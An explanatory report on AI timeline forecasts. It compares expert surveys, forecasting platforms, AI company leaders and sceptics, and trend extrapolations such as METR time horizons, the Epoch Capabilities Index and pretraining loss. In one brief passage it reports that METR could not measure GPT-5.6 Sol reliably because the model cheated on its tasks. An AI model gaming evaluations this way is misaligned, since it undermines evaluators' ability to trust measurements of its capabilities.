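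A second framing effect appears even when the milestone stays the same. According to AI Impacts, half of the participants in the 2023 survey estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half estimated the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Anyone with a settled probability curve in mind should be able to use it to answer either question. But researchers who named years reached 50% after 17 years (2040), while those who named probabilities reached it after 34 (2057).

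Respondents asked about fixed years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead) may take these as the sensible range and put a modest probability on the first simply because it is first. A low number also feels like a cautious answer to "how likely is this in ten years?", whereas the other version of the question makes everyone name the year when the probability reaches 50%. These explanations are guesses, but the effect is well established, since asking about fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

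The survey does not show which version is closer to the truth. The median researcher's 10% chance of HLMI within ten years comes from the version with later dates. A sceptic who quotes that figure is choosing the wording that favours their view, as is an enthusiast who quotes 2040.

Framing effects are less of a problem for comparisons between rounds, because AI Impacts kept the questions almost the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was below the 2022 figure of 37 years, which combined both versions of the question. The shift towards earlier dates therefore looks real, whether or not the dates themselves are accurate.

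Answers about AI are sometimes less sensitive to wording. In the 2023 survey, four versions of a question about outcomes as bad as human extinction got similar answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. By contrast, in a survey on existential risk that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, a change of wording altered the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000.

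Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts make choices of their own when they merge thousands of answers into one curve. A later section discusses these choices.

### What the 23% meant

A dispute over LEAP shows that the wording of a result can mislead as much as the wording of a question. The panel's first report described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. According to the report, experts on average gave this scenario a 23% chance, which is high for AI coming so close to surpassing the smartest humans by 2030.

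In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the actual state of AI. That share is different from the scenario's probability. If an expert expects 20 of 100 panellists to choose the rapid scenario, it doesn't follow that the expert gives that scenario a 20% chance.

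Suppose an expert is certain that progress by 2030 will be ambiguous, and that 23 of the 100 panellists will call it rapid. The expert answers 23%. A second expert thinks the outcome will be obvious to everyone: there is a 23% chance that all 100 will call it rapid and a 77% chance that none will. The expected share is

0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%

so the second expert gives the same answer. But the first sees no chance that most panellists will call progress rapid, and the second sees a 23% chance. The published average cannot distinguish between them.

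Another problem is that panellists choose the scenario that fits *best*, and AI could be closer to the rapid scenario than to the alternatives without having cured anything. For both reasons, the chance that experts gave to all those things happening could be well below 23%, but it can't be worked out from their answers.

The Institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the sentence in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But in December 2025, Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, was still telling readers that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

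LEAP's later AGI question avoids the most serious part of this problem because it asks for the probability that *more than half* of the panel will agree, which will either happen or not.

### Forecasters and AI safety leaders

People who forecast regularly have mostly given earlier dates than AI researchers. Eight members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, published their timelines in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. Their milestone was an AI that passes an adversarial Turing test, in which human judges try to identify the machine. The AI competes against a person who has better general knowledge than 95% of the population and may consult experts. Passing this test is demanding, but easier than outperforming the best person in every field.

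Members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) gave, on average, a 31% chance of such AI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The year by which they thought the chance would reach 50% averaged 2041, with individual answers from 2034 to 2060. A few months earlier, the group had put the chance by late 2042 at only 32%. Its members attributed the change partly to having thought longer about the question and partly to their experience with the latest AI systems. They also warned that their track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year, so it is weak evidence of their skill at forecasting decades ahead.

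Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit and revise forecasts, has more forecasters and a stricter milestone. More than 1,800 people have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria. A single unified system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. It must also do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The model car task requires robotics, which LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out.

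The median forecast on Metaculus was April 2030 in February 2025. By late October it had moved to June 2033, with a 25% chance by October 2028 and a 75% chance by June 2045. It was April 2033 when Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved a copy on 26 February 2026. The forecast date slipped by about three years during 2025, although AI was improving quickly. Some of that shift may come from the roughly 300 forecasters who joined in the meantime.

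Metaculus has a separate, less demanding question about "weakly general" AI. In June 2026, its median forecast was June 2028, about five years earlier than the median for the harder question. News reports that mention "the Metaculus forecast for AGI" could refer to either question.

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, runs a copy of the harder question and has shown an expected date in 2036. That date is a mean, which in forecasts of this kind is usually later than the median, so Manifold's traders are not necessarily more sceptical than the Metaculus crowd.

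People who work on AI risk are the most confident group. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, its organisers surveyed the leaders and thinkers they had invited, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Of the 59, 73% gave at least a 50% chance by 2035, and nobody chose a year after 2045 for the 50% mark.

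Several respondents said they gave later dates because the question included physical work. One said their date would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, and expected robots to be the limiting factor.

### The same question for everyone

These surveys are easier to compare if each result is stated as the probability of reaching the milestone by the end of 2036. Most surveys did not ask for this probability, so the last column of the table contains estimates. Each estimate comes from a straight line or smooth curve drawn through the probabilities respondents gave.

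| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Even odds by | Chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do all jobs (FAOL) | 2116 | Just under 10% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work | Between 2050 and 2065 | About 14% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do all tasks (HLMI) | 2047 | About 28% |
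| Samotsvety, January 2023 | AI passes a hard Turing test | 2041 | About 40% |
| Metaculus crowd, February 2026 | AI passes a hard Turing test and other tests | 2033 | About 60% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Machines can do 90% of jobs | 2033 | Roughly two-thirds |

The forecasts from 2023 are out of date. Advances in AI since then would probably raise them, though the fact that the milestones have not been reached in that time would lower them a little.

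Differences between the milestones cannot explain the whole range. The safety leaders' milestone is easier than LEAP's because it leaves out a tenth of all jobs, but harder because it includes a lot of physical work. The two groups answered within three months of each other, yet one thought the event likely by 2036 and the other thought it quite unlikely, so most of that difference must come from who was surveyed.

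The summit's organisers chose whom to invite, and people who expect AGI in 2080 have less reason to make a career of preventing its dangers, so they are probably scarce in the survey. Within the group, those who expected AGI earlier tended to see a higher risk of catastrophe, but the correlation between date and risk was weak (−0.25). The causation can also run the other way, since people who study AI closely may come to expect AGI soon and then decide to work on its risks, so the selection is not a reason to dismiss the answers. The survey cannot show whether early dates led people to work on AI risk or whether studying AI led them to both.

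AI researchers are also a selected group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader of Grace (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics they could compare, but they had no way to compare the opinions of researchers who didn't reply.

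In all three rounds, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, so a survey with a different mix of countries would have produced a different date.

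## What do AI company leaders and sceptics predict?

AI company leaders and their best-known critics have to defend their forecasts in public, unlike most survey respondents. The company leaders mostly expect AGI within about three years. Some of the critics focus on AI's effects and say little about dates, while others expect AGI within ten years but think it will need different technology.

### The company leaders

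Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has given the clearest series of dates. In March 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he said in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it was three to five years away, and in October that it was two to three. The latest date in his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in 19 months.

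He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'*. In one version, developers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. An AI that passed would rival the smartest humans in at least one field, so his AGI date is closer than most to a forecast of when AI will surpass the smartest humans. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a somewhat different kind of achievement, because a human had already stated the problem.

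Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In August 2023 he said that human-level AI could be two or three years away, according to Improve the News' *Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence, and When?*. He was describing a weaker system that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In January 2025 he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) suspected that powerful AI would come in "much less than 5 years". This forecast is compatible with his earlier dates but less precise, so it is much less likely to prove wrong.

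Amodei's later essays are mainly about slowing AI down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, which suggests that he considers those levels close. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added that AI was surpassing humans "in domain after domain".

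Sam Altman's position is the hardest to determine. In 2023 he and two colleagues said it was conceivable that AI would exceed expert level within ten years. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which means 2030 to 2035 if "a few" is between two and four. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by 龙, reports that by July 2026 he was saying that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. In August he predicted AGI by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026).

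In December Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", a point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that he also found it hard to have a strong intuition about how quickly things would happen.

OpenAI's research goals help to show what Altman means by AGI. In September 2026 he announced that the company had reached its goal of an AI research intern (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said "We may totally fail" when he set that goal, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. If AGI arrives in 2026 but an automated researcher might not exist in 2028, his AGI can't be a system that outperforms top experts in every field. His date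 for AGI is therefore a poor guide to when he expects AI to surpass the smartest humans.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has forecast when AI will be smarter than any human, which is the milestone closest to the one in this report. In 2020, according to Improve the News, he expected AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years. In March 2024 he expected AI smarter than any human in 2025 and AI smarter than all humans combined by 2029. In January 2026 he expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and AI smarter than all humans combined by 2030 or 2031. Both dates moved later by a year or two between 2024 and 2026, while Hassabis's forecasts have moved earlier.

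Some leaders' claims are too loose to count as forecasts. Gizmodo quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as saying that superintelligence is "in sight". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in August 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived for many tasks, although "general" means that it isn't limited to particular tasks.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped to invent the methods behind modern AI and now warn about its dangers. Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In May 2023, around the time he left Google, he shortened this to 5 to 20 years. He gave the same range in August 2025, which moved the dates from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045, a small shift for a range 15 years wide.

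Bengio also shortened his forecast. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but in July 2023 he expected superhuman AI in "between a few years and a couple of decades". Late 2036 falls near the middle of both men's ranges.

| Person | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AGI in 2030–2035 (March 2025) | AGI in 2028–2029 (October 2026) | Earlier |
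| Amodei | Smarter than almost all humans in 2026–2027 (January 2025) | Powerful AI well before 2031 (January 2026) | Unclear, vaguer |
| Altman | Superintelligence in about 2030–2035 (September 2024) | AGI by the end of 2026 (August 2026) | Unclear, different milestone |
| Musk | Smarter than any human in 2025 (March 2024) | The same in 2026–2027 (January 2026) | Later |
| Hinton | Smarter than people in 30–50 years or more (before 2023) | The same in 2030–2045 (August 2025) | Much earlier |
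| Bengio | Human-level AI in decades or centuries (before 2023) | Superhuman AI by about 2043 (July 2023) | Much earlier |

The company leaders' dates may also depend on politics. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. If governments or companies adopted such limits, AI that surpasses the smartest humans could arrive later than the leaders predict, even if they had judged the technology correctly.

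### The argument from slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that AI will change the world slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them, each of which has its own delays. Factories, for example, took about forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, with especially slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous.

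Company leaders accept part of this. Amodei has written that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", which Afifi-Sabet (2026) applies to bottlenecks in the physical world in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. According to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*, Altman thinks that a year of AI-assisted research could be worth 100 to 1,000 years of ordinary progress, but that a drug candidate found within weeks would still need trials, manufacturing and approval. They differ from the Princeton pair mainly on how long the delay is. Amodei estimates that powerful AI will take one to five years to spread through office jobs.

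The timeline of Hassabis's drug company supports the longer estimate. Isomorphic Labs, which he split off from DeepMind in 2021 to build on its successes in biology, planned to file its first application for a human trial by the end of 2026. Five years is a long time to reach the start of human testing for a company with some of the best AI in its field and about $2.7 billion of outside money.

However, slow adoption is mostly not a reason to expect a later crossing point. A system could outperform every doctor before hospitals had decided whether to buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument affects the date only where AI must be in use before it can improve, as with self-driving cars, which learn from unusual events on real roads. AI can improve at mathematics without being widely adopted, because a computer can check its proofs, and mathematics is where AI made its greatest advances in 2026.

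### The argument for two more decades

Ege Erdil argued for long timelines in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), and around then his median estimate for when AI could do any remote job was about 2045. Dislike of automation is unlikely to explain his view, since he left Epoch AI to co-found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work.

One of his arguments rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find easy what people find hard, and vice versa. Perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but evolution had very little time to shape our ability to do algebra. People therefore overrate an AI that excels at mathematics, because they expect it to handle everyday tasks, such as running an errand, as a person that good at mathematics could. He also doubts that AI researchers would speed up progress as much as one might expect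 from their number, since research needs experiments and computing power as well as thought.

The results of 2026 fit the first argument surprisingly well. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same season that Epoch's staff gave the best models a failing grade on ordinary office tasks. Someone judging only by the mathematics would have expected the models to find the office work easy.

The pace of improvement fits Erdil's date less well. The best AI system's success rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about nine months. For 2045 to be right, either that progress has to slow sharply or the last projects have to be far harder than the first. The second is plausible, since methods that work on a project with a clear specification may fail on one that depends on a client's unstated taste, but that difficulty would have to hold up progress for nearly two decades.

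### The argument from missing abilities

Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and François Chollet argue that today's AI lacks something essential that making it larger won't add, but they disagree about what is missing.

LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks language models learn too little about the physical world from text. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to found a company that builds "world models", AI that learns to predict what happens in its surroundings. In remarks listed by Improve the News, he expected AI to reach the level of a cat or dog years before it reaches human level.

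He has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long pieces of work. A model writes one small piece of text after another. If each piece has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, then the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is still correct is

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each piece of an answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-piece answer is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-piece answer almost never is.

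The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody fixes them. Even with one uncorrected error per million lines, the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had about a 1 in 24 million chance of being flawless. The proof passed because Lean rejects faulty steps, and the person or AI writing the proof can then try again. LeCun's argument is stronger where no checker like Lean exists, as GPT-6 Astra's false finding in Epoch's evaluation suggests.

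LeCun is sceptical about language models, but in October 2024 he said that getting human-level AI to work would take years, "if not a decade". That points to about 2034, so his scepticism doesn't extend to the ten-year assumption.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks that AI trained on examples fails unpredictably on cases unlike those examples, and that reliable AI will need to combine such training with explicit rules and symbols. Improve the News quotes him as expecting AGI eventually, "quite possibly before the end of this century". In 2022, after Musk wrote that he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. He named five tasks and said he would concede if AI could do three: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and translate arbitrary mathematical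 proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet.

The last of these must have looked very safe in 2022, but judging by this year's proofs in Lean, AI can probably now do it or come close. The prediction about the kitchen still looks safe. Marcus was also partly right about how AI would succeed at mathematics, because Lean is exactly the sort of rule-based system he said neural networks would need. His forecast about reliability looks better than his forecast about mathematics.

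Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and designs tests on which memorised knowledge is of little use. His ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an AI into an unfamiliar video game without telling it the rules or the goal. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a score of 100%. The underlying model, Claude Opus 5, scored only 30.16% by itself. 凤凰网 reported that Nvidia left the model unchanged but gave it a lasting memory and a supervisor program that redirected it when it kept repeating itself without making progress. Chollet objected within hours that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games, so its result was not a perfect score on the benchmark.

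He was right about the score, since developers can adapt a system to games they have already seen. But the improvement weakens the idea that only a new kind of model could do well, because engineers made much of the progress by adding fairly simple parts to an existing model. In 2025, Chollet shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. So two of the critics discussed here who are most associated with the argument that AI lacks certain abilities gave dates before 2036.

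### Researchers inside and outside the companies

Many scientists shared these doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

The survey question was not about dates, although people often quote the result as evidence for late ones. A respondent could think that AGI needs a new idea and expect someone to have it next year. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed since the survey, as companies have added long written reasoning, tools and teams of agents to their models. The survey is best read as a record of what researchers thought of scaling at the time. Fortune (2025) reported on the dispute that month and quoted the Cambridge researcher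 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought the matter deserved planning even if Altman and Amodei were "quite optimistic" about their dates.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that automates AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

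The participants disagreed more about how to get there. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path through steady improvement of today's systems, but the academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI.

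Company researchers said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their leaders encouraged these discussions. But an academic who brought it up risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", as one participant put it.

The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 14% took part. They found many of the invitees through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts. Academics who never think about the subject had little chance of being included, so the gap between companies and universities may be wider than it was in the interviews.

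### Who has reasons to be wrong?

Commercial interest is the most obvious reason to distrust the company leaders. AI companies need enormous investment, and some of the interviewed sceptics pointed out that companies gain by exaggerating to investors. If this incentive shapes their forecasts, we would expect leaders to give early dates, keep their milestones vague and become bolder when they need money. Altman's statements fit this pattern fairly well. 凤凰网 linked his end-of-2026 date to OpenAI's expected stock market listing, though he said in September that he had no timetable for one. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that he called his next models the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

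Some AI company leaders have called for limits on AI, which is some evidence that they are sincere, because a leader who only wanted to sell AI would be less likely to do so. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei has asked for legislation that would slow his own company. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, is unimpressed. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) points out that Anthropic has offered to wait only 14 days after training a leading model before using it to improve later ones. That is a small sacrifice for someone who believes what Amodei says he believes. Even a sincere leader can be too optimistic about his own company.

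Critics have commercial interests too. LeCun's company will do better if investors think language models are a dead end. Erdil is a useful exception because he gave late dates, even though early ones would presumably help him raise money for automating work.

Company leaders also know about models that the public hasn't seen. If this knowledge explains their confidence, former employees should be nearly as confident as current ones, because they have seen much the same things even though they no longer depend on the company. Field and colleagues found mixed views among the four former employees in their study. This is weak evidence that inside knowledge isn't the whole explanation, though people who leave may have been doubtful to begin with. One of the four said he was confident because he had seen arguments against further progress fail every couple of years. Outsiders could also have seen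 this, though later and less vividly.

People also choose where to work, and participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the leading companies. This would produce a gap between the two groups even if neither had learned anything from its surroundings, and the interviews don't distinguish between the two explanations. An older argument that expertise makes no difference was based on a spreadsheet error. Its evidence was a 2012 paper that found experts' AI predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced that finding to the error, which the 2012 paper's two writers acknowledged.

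Concern for their reputation probably pushes academics towards later dates. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough, and researchers remember decades of broken promises. The same concern should also make people slow to abandon a position they are known for. Hinton and Bengio abandoned theirs in 2023, though this meant concluding that their life's work might be dangerous. Their change of mind is therefore more persuasive than another early date from a chief executive. It is less persuasive as evidence about 2026, because both are now known for their warnings.

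Outsiders could be too sceptical because they are less familiar with the newest models, as with the physicists who laughed at the idea that AI might soon replace them. But they can also be less influenced by insiders' shared enthusiasm, and interview participants said that their colleagues tended to think as they did. Still, people who work closely with AI, such as Epoch's staff, aren't always impressed by it.

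## How does a trend become a date?

Company leaders and their critics mostly forecast by judgment, and each has reasons to lean one way. Forecasters can rely less on judgment by extrapolating a trend, assuming that a measured rate of progress will continue. They choose a measure of AI ability, work out how fast it has grown, choose the level that counts as surpassing humans, and calculate when the measure would reach it. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the room for disagreement is over which level to choose and whether growth will continue.

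A measure that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. In that case

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present value)

The base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the current level gives the number of doublings that remain. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, so a measure that doubles every six months would need 18 months.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasters often use the time horizon, a measure of task length that LEAP's experts also forecast. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and usually reports it for success rates of 50% and 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to complete it. An AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster.

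METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from how long the task takes humans, and finds the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%. The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from two hours to four.

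A model can consistently succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose a forecaster starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which METR measured in May 2026, and chooses 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, as the target. The number of doublings needed is

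log₂(2,000 ÷ 3.1) = 9.3

The doubling time depends on the year from which the trend is measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend. The table shows when an AI would reach three targets, counting from May 2026.

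| Doubling time | 2,000 hours (1 work-year) | 20,000 hours (10 work-years) | 2 million hours (1,000 work-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | August 2028 | June 2029 | January 2031 |
| 131 days | September 2029 | November 2030 | April 2033 |
| 196 days | May 2031 | February 2033 | September 2036 |

Raising the target tenfold adds only 3.3 doublings, which take about 10 months at the fastest rate and 21 months at the slowest. A forecaster can get a date in late 2036 from these numbers only by combining the slowest rate with a task that would take one person a thousand years.

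### How wide the error bars are

METR's estimates for individual models are very uncertain. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

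The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks and the newest models can do most of them. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

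Even large errors of this kind have a limited effect on the date. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 12 times the bottom, but that is only 3.6 doublings, or 16 months at the 131-day rate. An error in the doubling time matters more because it applies to every doubling still to come. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts the one-year target anywhere from January 2029 to June 2030.

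*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of starting year matters more than either effect, because switching from the trend since 2024 to the trend since 2019 delays the one-year target by 33 months.

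### Percentages and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks an AI gets right, which can't grow exponentially for long because it can't exceed 100%. Percentage points also don't measure progress evenly. An AI that goes from 2% to 4% gains 2 points and one that goes from 10% to 20% gains 10, but both double their successes. A common way to compare such gains is by the odds of success, which are the ratio of successes to failures. The first AI's odds go from 1:49 to 1:24 and the second's from 1:9 to 1:4, so both slightly more than double. A rise from 96% to 98% multiplies the odds by the same factor as a rise from 2% to 4%.

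The choice between extending a score and extending its odds can change a forecast by years. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects, the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% between October 2025 and July 2026. If the score keeps gaining 13.6 points every nine months, it will reach 90% in about August 2030. If its odds keep growing by the same factor, it will reach 59% in April 2027 and about 90% in January 2028. Two measurements can't show which projection is right, and steady growth in the odds is itself an assumption about how the projects vary in difficulty.

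The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses part of this problem by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the framework, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using models tested on several of the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and adding new models can shift earlier scores by a few points.

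Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Extending the 14-point trend from the scores of late 2024 gives 167 to 169 for that date, so the record is roughly four to six months ahead of the trend.

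Since the ECI rises in a straight line, the calculation is simpler and only requires dividing the points still needed by 14. But nobody knows what score would mean surpassing the smartest humans. A forecaster who thinks 200 is enough gets a date in late 2028, and one who thinks it takes 300 gets late 2035. Ten more years at this rate would bring the index to about 314. The gap between that score and today's record is seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

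### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI published a third kind of measure in November 2026. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and their loss measures how badly they do it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in AI comes mostly from this stage and that developers should track it.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the data for METR. OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. In the usual units, the probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about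 17%.

The new rate would mean very rapid progress if it continued, but the change may be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together. If that is the explanation, the average over the whole period (about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate) is a better guide than the last nine months. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

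Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the ECI's current pace, a gain that size takes more than a year and a half. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who published his company's falling loss curve in December, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss leaves this stage out.

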